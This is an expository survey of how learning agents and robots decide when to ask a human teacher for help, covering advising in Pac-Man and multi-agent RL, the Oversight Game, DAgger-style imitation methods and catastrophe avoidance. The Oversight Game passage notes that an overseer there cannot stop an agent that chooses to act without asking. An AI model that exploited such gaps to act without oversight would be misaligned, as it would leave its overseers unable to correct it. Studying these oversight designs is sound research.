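The problem with Ask Uncertain is that few states pass both the learner's test and the teacher's, because the learner asks only where it estimates a small gap and the teacher advises only where the gap is large. If the learner's Q-values were as accurate as the teacher's, no state would pass both. The few states that do pass, such as the second junction in the table, do so while the learner is still badly wrong.

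The budget makes this worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of all states are important but 2% of the learner's requests concern them. Even if the learner made a mistake in every important state, the teacher would have to consider 4,500 requests to give 90 pieces of advice. By watching instead, the teacher would find 90 important states among 900.

Ask Unfamiliar fails less directly, because whether a state is new has little to do with whether it is dangerous.

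The three learner rules performed about equally well when the teacher used no importance test of its own, but very differently when it used one. A designer therefore can't choose the learner's rule by testing it alone, because a rule that is good for requesting advice may be poor for selecting what a particular teacher should look at.

### What changes when the learner already has some skill

In the experiments so far, the learner had played 100 games alone before the teaching began. The joint method saved far more attention when the learner first played 300 games alone. The teacher then assessed 92,163 fewer states than under constant watching, compared with 7,671 fewer after 100 games alone, and the teaching period was only 10 games longer.

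The reduction alone is larger than the total of 72,382 states that constant watching had taken with the less experienced learner, so constant watching must have taken many more states with the better one. This is probably because a better learner makes fewer mistakes, so the teacher has to watch for longer to use up the budget. The learner's Q-values had also become more accurate, which made its requests more useful.

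This suggests letting a learner practise alone before asking for anyone's time. The method saved the most attention when the learner had already played 300 games, but the teacher's advice also helped least then, because the learner had less left to improve.

Practising alone can also teach a learner bad habits. In another experiment, the learner first played 150 games of a version of Pac-Man without power pellets. By the time the pellets appeared, it had learned to give them little weight. Without advice it never learned to eat ghosts, but with a teacher it improved quickly.

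Ask Important was still the best rule for the learner in this experiment, but Ask Unfamiliar did better than before because states close to a pellet were now both important and new to the learner. Ask Uncertain eventually led to higher scores than Ask Unfamiliar, but took significantly more of the teacher's attention. Unfamiliarity may therefore be a better reason to call the teacher when the surroundings have changed than when the learner needs more practice.

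Amir and colleagues also tried hiding the learner's intended action from the teacher. The teacher then advised in every important state the learner asked about, even when the learner would have acted correctly anyway. The learner's scores fell, and the teacher assessed fewer states because the unnecessary advice used up the budget sooner. A low attention total can therefore mean that the teacher wasted advice and then stopped watching, so the total is meaningful only alongside the learner's performance.

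### How much of the saving would a person notice?

Neither of the two attention measures includes the effort of coming back to the learner after each call. For a person, the joint method saves attention only if

$$A_{\text{joint}} + kN < A_{\text{watching}},$$

where each $A$ is the number of states assessed, $N$ is the number of separate calls and $k$ is the cost of returning to the learner, measured in states.

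Amir and colleagues don't report $N$. If each call led to ten states of watching on average, there would be about 6,500 calls, and the saving of 7,671 states would disappear if each return took more attention than watching 1.2 states. At one second per state, that is about enough time for someone waiting for a kettle to boil, perhaps, but not for someone drafting a contract. With the more experienced learner, each return could take many times as much attention before the saving disappeared.

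The thresholds are another obstacle. Amir and colleagues chose 50 and 200 by trial and error, and both figures are in Pac-Man points, so a delivery robot would need different ones. A fixed threshold also becomes easier to exceed if the learner's Q-values grow as it improves, so the learner may ask for help more often even though it needs less.

The learner in these experiments also had the advantage of describing the game by seven features that people had designed. Once it learned from a few accidents that a feature meant danger, it could recognise the same danger in places it had never visited. A learner that works from raw camera images might take much longer to learn which states matter, and its recall would be lower until it did.

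Finally, the simulated teacher evaluated every request with the same care. In the invented example, a human teacher would turn down 82% of requests. People who approve nearly every request can stop reading them, and a teacher who declines nearly all of them might too.

### Learners that advise one another

*Agents Teaching Agents*, a survey by Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020), treats assessing each request as a normal part of the teacher's role when the learner initiates teaching. Most later joint methods, though, dropped the assumption that one side is an expert.

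*Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) describes a team in which every agent is still learning and any of them can advise the others. An agent that is unsure in a state asks all the teammates it can reach for advice. Each teammate decides whether it knows the state well enough to answer. If several answer, the agent follows the majority.

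Both decisions depend on $n$, the number of times an agent has visited the state. The probabilities of asking and of answering are

$$P_{\text{ask}} = (1 + v_a)^{-\sqrt{n}}, \qquad P_{\text{give}} = 1 - (1 + v_g)^{-\sqrt{n}\, I(s)},$$

where $I(s)$ is the importance of the state by the answering agent's Q-values, and $v_a$ and $v_g$ are constants. With the constants that da Silva and colleagues used, 0.5 and 1.5, an agent always asks in a new state, asks 44% of the time after four visits and 13% of the time after 25. A teammate with 25 visits answers 84% of the time if the importance is 0.4, but only 9% of the time if it is 0.02.

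Multiplying importance by experience gives less weight to gaps in states the agent has rarely visited. After only two visits, a large gap may be due to luck, and the agent's teammates should not rely on it.

The researchers tested the method in simulated robot soccer, where three attackers learned to score against an expert goalkeeper. Each agent could receive advice up to 1,000 times and give it up to 1,000 times. When all three started untrained, they scored significantly more often than attackers without advice, starting around game 1,400 of 5,000, and they used less than 40% of their budgets. In a comparison team, each agent advised one fixed teammate whenever its own Q-values indicated that the state was important. This team did significantly worse than attackers without advice for several hundred early games and never gained from the advice.

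So when the adviser is also a beginner, importance alone is a poor basis for choosing when to give advice. The same applies to a human teacher who is new to a task, since she may be sure a moment is critical without having seen enough to know.

Two features of the method would be awkward for people. First, every request goes to all teammates, so each member of a group of human supervisors would have to consider it, yet the budgets count only the advice that agents receive and give. Second, an unanswered request does not use up any of the budget of the agent that sent it, so nothing discourages that agent from asking again in the next game.

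Counting visits works only when states repeat. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) replaced the count with a neural network's measure of novelty, which they later adapted into advice novelty. An agent asks for advice when a state's novelty is above 10 and answers other agents' requests when it is below 3. Between those thresholds it does neither, because the state is too familiar to ask about but still too new to give advice on.

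Three agents had to spread out over a small grid and cover three landmarks. In one test, the team combined a beginner, a half-trained agent and a well-trained one, and teams finished at about the same level with or without advice. In the other test, each agent had trained on a different arrangement of the grid. The best version of joint advising raised these teams' average score over training by about 7%, and their final score from 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 is the score of hand-written expert agents.

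In that second test, agents that answered any request about a familiar state helped more than those that also checked whether the state was important. İlhan and colleagues suggest that importance may be misleading when the agents are experts on different situations. They ran each version only ten times and compared many versions at several points in training, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

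Castagna (2025) objects to this approach in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that sender and receiver can't feasibly coordinate before every action. Castagna instead has agents exchange batches of experience from time to time. People might find batches easier too, but a batch arrives after the actions it describes, so it can't stop a mistake in progress.

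### What could a learner learn from a refusal?

The learner in Pac-Man ignored what it could have learned from the teacher's refusals. If the teacher declines to advise in a quiet corridor, the learner could conclude that the choice there doesn't matter and stop asking about similar corridors. Amir and colleagues proposed, as future work, that the learner use the teacher's responses to model which states are important.

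In the invented example, the learner would have 500 labelled cases, 90 in which the teacher advised and 410 in which they declined. If the model then prevented half of the false alarms without missing any important state, the teacher would get 295 requests instead of 500, and precision would rise from 18% to 31%.

Under Correct Important, a teacher's refusal to give feedback can mean either that the state is unimportant or that the learner's intended action is already right. A learner that confuses the two might stop asking at a dangerous junction because it chose correctly there once. The teacher could prevent this by giving a reason, but that takes more effort than declining.

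The learner also gets no labels for states in which it didn't ask, so the model can't discover the ten important ones it missed. The learner could ask in a random 5% of the states where it normally wouldn't. In the example, it would make 25 extra requests and find, on average, 0.5 missed states. Improving recall this way would be slow and take a lot of the teacher's attention.

By contrast, Ilhan and colleagues' work on advice novelty treats a teacher who refuses as absent. Only advice lowers their measure of novelty, so a refusal doesn't make the learner any less likely to ask again. This is sensible if the teacher has lost the connection, but if the teacher has looked at the state and decided it doesn't matter, the learner will keep bothering the teacher about it. The teacher model in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* doesn't solve this problem, because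 it predicts what the teacher would advise, not when the teacher would decline.

### When both sides learn their part

In the methods so far, the designers chose the rules for asking and answering. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) lets both sides learn them. An agent with a fixed policy proposes an action, then chooses whether to *play* (carry it out) or *ask*. At the same time, the overseer chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the overseer oversees, in which case the overseer can change it.

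This is the two-stage filter, except that both sides choose at the same time. It has the same weakness, because the overseer can't stop an agent that decides to play. Overman and Bayati chose this limit to represent situations where forced intervention is impossible or impractical.

The agent and the overseer receive the same reward. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid on which patches of lava had appeared since its training. Entering lava reduced the reward by 50 points, and each act of asking or overseeing reduced it by 0.1. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random safe move. At first, both sides intervened about half the time, and about 15% of runs broke the safety rule. After 2,500 rounds of training, no runs broke it, and by the end both sides intervened about 28% of the time.

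The researchers then gave both roles to language models, which handled tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. Each task had two or three risky points, where the instructions were ambiguous or the action could do harm. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer chose to oversee at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under their assumptions, any independence that benefits the agent can't harm the human. They assume that the value of the game to each side is the sum of a shared part and a private part that depends only on what the *other* side does. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the shared part must have risen, because the agent can't affect its own private part. The human gains the same amount from the shared part. Her private part doesn't fall when the agent asks less, because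 the proof also assumes that questions are a burden to her.

The guarantee depends on how closely the two sides' rewards match. If each side's reward can differ from a common one by up to $\kappa$ per step, the human may lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used to train the lava agent's original policy, this limit is 40 points, almost as bad as stepping into lava. The actual loss can be far smaller. In a version of the lava experiment with unequal costs, the two sides still learned to avoid every violation.

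An overseer that learns by trial and error has to let accidents happen, which is acceptable in a simulation. A person would use her own judgement instead, but she might gradually come to trust an agent that had been reliable for a long time.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the game to a case in which each side has private information. The agent must ask to find out whether the human chose to trust or oversee, so asking is also a way to learn about her. If the agent asks only when something seems wrong, rather than about everything, its request also warns the human, and she can take that into account when she corrects the action.

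### Have people tried any of this?

None of these experiments with joint methods had a human teacher. Amir and colleagues used a trained Pac-Man agent as the teacher, the soccer and landmark agents taught one another, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. Amir and colleagues planned to study people's attention to semi-autonomous systems and use the results in the learner's rule for when to ask, but their Pac-Man experiments don't include this.

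Research on related kinds of teaching has the same bias. Castagna's thesis lists 14 studies in which a teacher guides a learner, and only two used a human teacher. The person gave rewards in one study and demonstrations or other experience to learn from in the other. Neither study had the person weigh up requests for advice on the next action. Taylor and colleagues point out one practical reason for the bias: programs can supply far more data than people. They add that who should start the exchange matters even more with human teachers, because people give less advice.

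Silva and colleagues mention a gentler way of sharing the decision, from work by Peng and others in 2016 on learning from non-experts. The learner slows down when it has little confidence in what it is doing. The teacher still decides when to step in, but the slowdown gives a visible hint about where to look and more time to react. Unlike a request, it doesn't require an answer, so a busy teacher can ignore it. But the teacher has to have the learner in view to notice the change, and a learner that is confidently wrong won't slow down.

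## How do robots that learn from demonstrations decide when to call a person?

The learners in Pac-Man had a score to learn from, and the teacher's advice mostly helped them improve faster. Many robots have no such score. It is hard, for example, to write a formula for how well a robot has folded a cloth, but a person can easily show the robot how to fold one. In *imitation learning*, the teacher, called the *expert*, demonstrates a task, and the robot learns to choose the action the expert would choose in each state.

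The simplest form of learning from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*. The expert does the task a few dozen times while a program records every state and action, and a neural network learns to predict the action from the state. The expert can leave after the demonstrations. But a robot trained this way often goes wrong after its first small mistake, and most fixes require the expert to return.

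### Why small copying errors grow

Suppose a delivery robot learns to drive along a corridor by imitating a person who always keeps to the middle. It copies her well but once steers slightly too far left. It is now closer to the wall than she ever was, so no demonstration covers this state. Its next action is a guess, which may take it even closer.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how a robot that makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over a task of $T$ steps. Roughly, the square arises because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, with a chance of about $\epsilon$ at each, and a robot that never recovers then goes wrong for the rest of the run, which is $T/2$ steps on average. With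 one mistake in 1,000 steps and a task of 100 steps, that makes about five mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the number of mistakes.

### Labels for the robot's own states

Ross and colleagues' solution was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the expert's advice in the states that the robot itself gets into:

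1. The robot learns a first policy from the expert's demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task, and a program records every state it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. The expert labels each of these states with the action she would take there.
4. The robot adds the new labels to all the earlier ones, learns a new policy from the whole collection and tries again.

In the corridor, the expert would label the position near the wall "steer right", and the robot would learn to get back to the middle.

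After enough rounds, the robot's mistakes add at most about $uT\epsilon$ to the total cost, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small, and doubling the length of the task only doubles this limit. But if a wrong action can send the robot down a staircase, $u$ may be as large as the cost of failing the whole task, and the guarantee is no better than for behavioural cloning.

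DAgger takes a lot of attention because the expert has to label every state. It is also awkward to teach with. If the expert labels states by turning a steering wheel while the robot drives, the car doesn't respond to her, and *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that people need this response to steer well. DAgger can also let the expert's action through at random steps, but then the car seems to respond with a delay. Drivers may change their steering to compensate, and the robot then learns from the changed steering.

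### When the person decides to take over

Kelly and colleagues' alternative, HG-DAgger, is *human-gated*, meaning the person watching decides when to take control. She lets the robot drive until it reaches a state she considers unsafe, steers it back to safety without interference, and returns control. The robot learns only from the stretches she drove.

They tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres. All the robots began with 10,000 labels from ordinary driving, then trained for five more rounds with up to 2,000 labels per round. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds, when the robot was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect the apparent delay spoiled the driver's labels.

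Kelly and colleagues also trained a real car, using a simulated road and obstacles that only the expert and the car could see. Across five obstacle arrangements, the car left the road six times and had one collision when trained by behavioural cloning. It left the road once and had one collision when trained with DAgger, and did neither when trained with HG-DAgger. The researchers consider this too little data for firm conclusions.

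Human-gated control is a form of teacher-initiated advising, so the expert has to watch all the time. By the last round of training, the robot avoided danger so well that the driver had less to correct and produced fewer labels than planned. Rare mistakes are also easy to miss. Kelly and colleagues note that their method is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

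The driver's interventions also provided a threshold for dangerous uncertainty. The robot's policy was an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained for the same task, and a program recorded how much the networks' outputs differed whenever the driver took over. The threshold was the average over the last quarter of these records. In simulation, the robot had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started from states where its uncertainty was above the threshold as from states where it was below.

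Kelly and colleagues proposed using such a measure to hand over control automatically. But a driver's slow reactions could make the threshold too high. If uncertainty grows as the car gets into trouble, a driver who reacts late takes over when uncertainty is already high, and a robot using this threshold would also call late.

### Predicting a disagreement without asking

In *robot-gated* control, the robot decides when to call, so the person can do something else in the meantime. This decision is hard because the robot has to judge whether its action is wrong without seeing what the expert would do.

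*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduces SafeDAgger, which trains a second network to decide when to call the expert. This network predicts from the camera image whether the robot's steering would differ from the expert's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. If it would, the expert takes over, and the robot learns from what the expert does. At the start of training, the difference exceeded 0.05 in about 22% of the recorded states.

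On simulated racing tracks, even a robot trained only by behavioural cloning completed all its laps when the second network could call the expert. The expert drove 7% of the time on an empty track and 11% in traffic, and its share fell as SafeDAgger training continued. Zhang and Cho warn that constant labelling exhausts a human operator, but their expert was a program that read the positions of other cars from the simulator and could take over instantly. In an additional run, the network predicted disagreement one second ahead, with similar results, though one second gives a person who has been reading very little time to take over.

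Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of danger. A robot arm moving through empty space can stray several centimetres from the expert's path without harm, but a few millimetres may matter when it grasps a ring. A single tolerance will therefore be too strict for some movements or too loose for others.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, addressed this by also measuring the robot's uncertainty, which they call *doubt*. Networks trained on the same demonstrations tend to agree in familiar states, because the demonstrations determine the answer, but they extrapolate differently in unfamiliar states.

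In a hypothetical example, five networks output steering angles of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 degrees in a familiar corridor, and −20, 0, 5, 15 and 30 degrees beside an unfamiliar obstacle. The average angles are similar, at 10 and 6 degrees, but the variance is 0.4 in the corridor and 274 beside the obstacle.

EnsembleDAgger lets the robot act only if its uncertainty is low and its action is close to the expert's. In tests on a simulated running robot, the uncertainty rule alone worked better than the closeness rule alone, and combining them worked better still. The closeness rule requires the expert's action even in states where the robot ends up acting, so the method makes training safer but would not let a person leave the robot alone. Menda and colleagues say that reducing requests to the expert was not their aim. Once the robot has been trained, its uncertainty can be measured without the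 expert, so later methods could use it to decide when to call a person.

Disagreement among the robot's networks indicates danger only if experts avoid dangerous states, which Menda and colleagues assume they do. A driver who avoids walls gives few demonstrations near them, so the networks disagree there. But some tasks require a delicate step every time, such as putting a ring over a peg. The robot then has many demonstrations of the riskiest moment, and its networks may agree closely even as it fails.

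### Fewer and longer takeovers

SafeDAgger uses one threshold both to call the person and to release her. If the predicted disagreement hovers around the threshold, control can pass back and forth every few steps. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, treated each change of control as a cost in itself. They calculate the burden on the person as

$$B = L \cdot C + D,$$

where $C$ is the number of context switches, $D$ the number of actions she takes, and $L$ the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, because she has to take control and give it back each time, so the burden is $20L + 20$. Two takeovers of ten actions each give $4L + 20$. If she has to walk over to the robot and a switch takes as long as 30 actions, the totals are 620 and 140, although she does the same amount of steering in both cases.

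LazyDAgger has two thresholds, like a thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The robot calls a person when the predicted disagreement between their actions is high, and takes control back only when the disagreement has fallen well below that level. While the person is in control, the robot can measure the disagreement instead of predicting it, by comparing its proposed action with the person's actual one.

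In three simulated tasks with robots that walk or run, LazyDAgger switched control between robot and person 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger. But each takeover by the person lasts longer, which can mean more work at the controls. In the task with the largest reduction, LazyDAgger's total burden on the person was lower no matter how little time a switch took. In the other two, it was lower only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in one task and 7.6 in the other.

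The expert in these tasks was a trained program. During training, LazyDAgger added random noise to the expert's actions so that the robot would see a wider range of states. A person whose actions were altered this way might start to overcorrect, as Kelly and colleagues feared, but a program would not.

In another test, without the noise or further learning, a human supervisor helped a real robot arm. The arm had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. Each method had ten attempts.

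| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 | 8 |
| Context switches in total | 53 | 21 |
| Person's actions in total | 34 | 43 |
| Failures because the robot didn't call | 3 | 2 |
| Failures because it ran out of actions | 5 | 0 |

LazyDAgger kept the person in control a little longer, so she could finish the difficult alignment, while SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot too early. But both of LazyDAgger's failures were missed calls, in which the robot carried on although its action was far from the right one. Having two thresholds doesn't prevent missed calls, because both methods use the same prediction to decide whether to call. The person can't prevent them either if she has turned to other work.

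### Novelty, risk and a budget of calls

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, gave the robot two separate reasons to call. One is *novelty*, measured by how much an ensemble of five networks disagrees. The other is *risk*, the estimated chance that the robot will fail if it carries on alone:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a).$$

Here $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ estimates the chance of reaching the goal after action $a$ in state $s$, reduced slightly for delay. The risk estimate covers risky states that a measure of the robot's uncertainty can miss. For example, a ring stuck against the side of a peg may be familiar to the robot, but the risk is high because the robot often fails from there.

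Risk measures how badly the robot would do alone, but the value of calling a person depends on how much better the person would do. If a task is likely to fail whoever is in control, the risk is high but a call is worth little.

The person sets one number, the share of steps at which she is willing to be called. If she chooses 1%, the robot ranks all the states it has visited by novelty and by risk, and calls her when a new state would be in the top 1% on either list. It takes control back when its proposed action is close to hers and the risk is below the median. Setting a share is easier than choosing a threshold in units that mean nothing to her, but because either list can trigger a call, she may get up to twice as many calls as she asked for. In one test with the share set to 1%, novelty led to calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, almost 2% in total.

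In that test, a person trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. Each method had 10,000 steps of training after 30 demonstrations. The last column leaves out the initial demonstrations.

| Method | Success without help afterwards | Takeovers in training | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24% | 334 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48% | 82 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 124 | 1,705 |
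| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 84 | 4,153 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best robot with a quarter as many takeovers as SafeDAgger. But the person controlled the arm for 42% of the training, because the budget limits how often the robot calls, not how long each takeover lasts. An average takeover lasted about 49 steps, compared with 14 under HG-DAgger. Some of the robot's advantage probably came from having more demonstrations. When the risk estimate was removed, the person controlled the arm for only 936 steps, but the robot succeeded 49% of the time.

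Hoque and colleagues also used a surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight. After training with 27 takeovers, the ThriftyDAgger robot succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, compared with 10 for the HG-DAgger robot after 31 takeovers. When a person could help, both succeeded every time. The two methods therefore performed about equally well in this test, but HG-DAgger required someone to watch throughout.

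### Ten people, three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues tested how the methods affect people who have other work to do. Ten participants, aged 18 to 37, supervised three simulated robots that were putting rings over pegs. Each participant tried all four methods in random order.

Under the three robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. They then switched screens, steered the robot by keyboard until it took back control, helped any other robots in the queue and returned to the game. Under HG-DAgger, participants had no card game and had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. Each trial lasted 350 steps, or about ten minutes under the robot-gated methods.

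| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings placed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Seconds spent steering | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Card pairs found | none (no game) | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots placed 80% more rings than with either of the next best methods, and participants found 58% more card pairs than with LazyDAgger. People who watched constantly did no better with the rings than people who played cards and waited for LazyDAgger to call them. The constant watchers also had to pay attention for the whole trial, which lasted 793 seconds under HG-DAgger.

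Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more mentally demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. They found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, and SafeDAgger's frequent calls left them little time for the cards. ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger received similar ratings, so ThriftyDAgger's extra calls didn't come with a noticeably lighter workload.

These results are among the few in this field that show how the timing of calls affects people. But SafeDAgger's tolerance was set so that about 20% of states counted as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger's budget was set to 1%. With a higher tolerance, SafeDAgger would have called less often, so part of the difference in frustration may come from the settings rather than the rules for calling.

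The trials were also too short for a typical vigilance decrement, although each participant did four of them. Hoque and colleagues measured how long the robots stood idle, but did not report how quickly people answered the chime. A slow answer did no harm because the ring just lay on the table, so the study cannot show whether the calls would come early enough for a person to respond safely in a car. Participants also watched three robots at once, and human-gated control might do better with only one.

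### Learning when an expert would step in

Novelty and risk are indirect signs that a robot needs help. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that these signs often don't match the moments when a person would step in. Their Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) tries to learn those moments from the human expert's interventions.

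Training starts with up to two runs under human-gated control, in which the expert watches and takes over whenever she chooses. These runs produce the first records of her actions, which the robot uses to learn a *proxy Q-function*, $Q^I(s,a)$. Its value is high when the expert would probably take over if the robot took action $a$ in state $s$, so it doesn't estimate a reward as an ordinary Q-value does.

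For each state in which the expert acted, the robot compares her action $a_h$ with the action $a_r$ that its current policy would choose. The proxy learns a target of −1 for her action. If the robot's action differs from hers by more than a tolerance, the proxy also learns a target of +1 for the robot's action. In a formula, it minimises the average of

$$\left(Q^I(s,a_h)+1\right)^2 + f(a_r,a_h)\left(Q^I(s,a_r)-1\right)^2,$$

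where $f$ is 1 if the squared difference between the two actions is above the tolerance $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. In tasks with a few separate actions, such as turning left or opening a door, any different action counts as a deviation.

These targets cover only states in which the expert has acted. To extend them, the robot also adjusts each value towards a slightly reduced version of the highest value in the next state. A state that leads to trouble therefore gets a higher value before the trouble arrives, and the robot can call earlier. Without this step, success in a driving task fell from 0.82 to 0.57.

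The robot calls the expert when the value of its intended action exceeds the 95th percentile of the values in the states it has visited while acting alone, so only the most worrying 5% of those states exceed the threshold. The expert then stays in control until the robot's proposed action is within a set tolerance of hers. This tolerance is the average squared difference between their actions in the expert's records.

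### Why the requests become rarer

Suppose the expert steers 0.1 to the left to avoid a traffic cone, the robot would steer 0.4, and the tolerance for the squared difference is 0.02 (invented figures). The squared difference is 0.09, which is above the tolerance, so the robot's action has a target of +1. After more training, the robot would steer 0.15. The squared difference is now 0.0025, which is below the tolerance, so only the −1 target for the expert's action remains. Because the two actions are almost the same, the network gives the robot's action a low value too, and the robot stops calling a person at the cone.

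An ensemble's uncertainty can stay high where the robot already acts correctly, or be low where it keeps making the same mistake. In a small driving test with cones and a roadblock on a straight road, AIM called a person only near the obstacles after 2,000 training steps and not at all after 4,000, when ThriftyDAgger was still calling near the obstacles.

AIM's threshold partly counteracts the decline in requests. It is a percentile, so if all the values fell together, the threshold would fall too and the robot would keep calling. Requests probably still become rarer because the percentile includes states from the robot's earlier, worse attempts, and a better robot seldom returns to those states.

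The decline was also less clear in a larger driving task. Over all of training, the expert controlled 24% of AIM's steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's. AIM produced a better driver with about the same amount of expert control.

### Results at 2,000 expert steps

Cai and colleagues compared the methods in two simulated tasks. In the driving task, a car had to reach its destination in heavy traffic. In the grid-world task, an agent had to find its way through several rooms and open the doors between them. The researchers allowed each method at most 2,000 *expert-involved steps* and then tested the robot without help. The driving success rates are averages over five training runs.

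| Method | Driving: expert-controlled / total steps | Driving success | Grid world: expert-controlled / total steps | Grid-world success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 900 / 2,000 | 0.61 | 200 / 2,000 | 0.20 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 2,000 / 3,600 | 0.60 | 2,000 / 5,600 | 0.38 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 / 9,500 | 0.58 | 2,000 / 7,400 | 0.42 |
| AIM | 1,900 / 7,700 | 0.82 | 400 / 4,400 | 0.63 |

The experts succeeded 84% of the time in the driving task and 78% in the grid world, so AIM's success rate in driving was almost as high as its expert's.

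AIM's result against ThriftyDAgger is strong because both methods are robot-gated and Cai and colleagues counted their steps in the same way. In the grid world, AIM succeeded more often than ThriftyDAgger with a fifth as many steps from the expert.

The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on which steps count towards the limit of 2,000. Every step counts under a human-gated method like HG-DAgger, because the expert has to watch throughout, but only the steps that the expert controls count under a robot-gated method like AIM. HG-DAgger therefore had to stop after 2,000 steps of driving, while AIM had 7,700 steps and more than twice as many expert actions to learn from.

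This count is reasonable if watching takes as much attention as driving and waiting for a call takes none. But a person who expects a call loses some attention while waiting, as Mackworth's observers did when they expected a telephone message. The count also leaves out context switches. AIM's 1,900 expert-controlled steps could be 19 takeovers of 100 steps or 950 takeovers of two steps, and by LazyDAgger's formula these would place very different burdens on a person.

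Cai and colleagues also ran a test that helps separate the effect of the calls' timing from the effect of the amount of practice. They trained new robots from scratch on the same number of expert actions from each method. AIM's data was about as useful as data from Proxy Value Propagation, a human-gated method whose success rate in the driving task had been 0.62. So AIM's calls were about as well timed as the interventions of an expert who watched constantly. Its higher success rate probably came from more expert actions and more practice within the limit.

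### An expert that is always ready

All the experts in these tests were neural networks. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not experiment with people and that human demonstrations may contain mistakes. They chose networks because experiments with people take a long time and give very different results from one trial to the next, but a method for calling people must also handle that variation.

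The choice also made AIM's main task easier. In the first two runs, the neural expert took over whenever its action differed from the robot's by more than a tolerance. The proxy Q-function uses the same kind of rule to decide which of the robot's actions get a target of +1, so AIM learned to predict a rule that its designers had already built into it. A person might depart from this rule by tolerating a clumsy turn on an empty road, taking over early because a lorry makes her nervous, or missing a mistake altogether.

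People also do the same task in different ways. If a driver passes a cone sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, a robot that always passes on the left will differ from her about half the time. AIM would then learn to call her at a cone the robot can already handle. Menda and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the expert has one main way of acting in each state.

A neural expert takes control in the same step as the robot's call, but a person first has to look up and understand the situation. AIM's values rise before trouble starts, but Cai and colleagues don't report how many seconds of warning this gives. A designer would have to measure how long people take to respond in the task and make the robot either call at least that far ahead or stop safely while it waits.

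## How often must an agent ask when mistakes cannot be undone?

In Cai and colleagues' driving task, the trained car failed to reach its destination in almost one run in five, and each time it started again. A delivery robot that wrecks itself on a staircase has no second attempt. When a single mistake can be final, the usual ways of scoring a learner are misleading, and a person may have to answer far more questions.

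### How an average can hide a disaster

Suppose two robots each take 1,000 steps. The first has a 99.9% chance of getting through each step without irreparable damage. The second is perfectly safe on 999 steps and certain to fall down the stairs on the other. Both average 99.9% safety per step. But the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the chances at each step, which is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, for the first robot and zero for the second. Watching the second robot on its 999 safe steps would not save it if a supervisor looked away at the stairs.

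Mathematical guarantees for learning agents usually concern *regret*, the total shortfall in reward compared with a good policy. A typical guarantee is that the average regret per step approaches zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is on course to meet it, because its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, even though its total number of mistakes has grown tenfold. That growth matters much more when each mistake is a fall down the stairs than when it is a missed dot in a maze.

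Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too costly. Some researchers assume that the agent periodically returns to the start, others that no action has permanent effects, or that actions don't influence what the agent meets next. These assumptions let an agent try everything and keep what works. Without them, an untried action could lead to lasting success or to disaster, and an agent on its own can find out which only by trying it. The agent therefore needs information from another source, such as a person.

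### A person who blocks fatal actions

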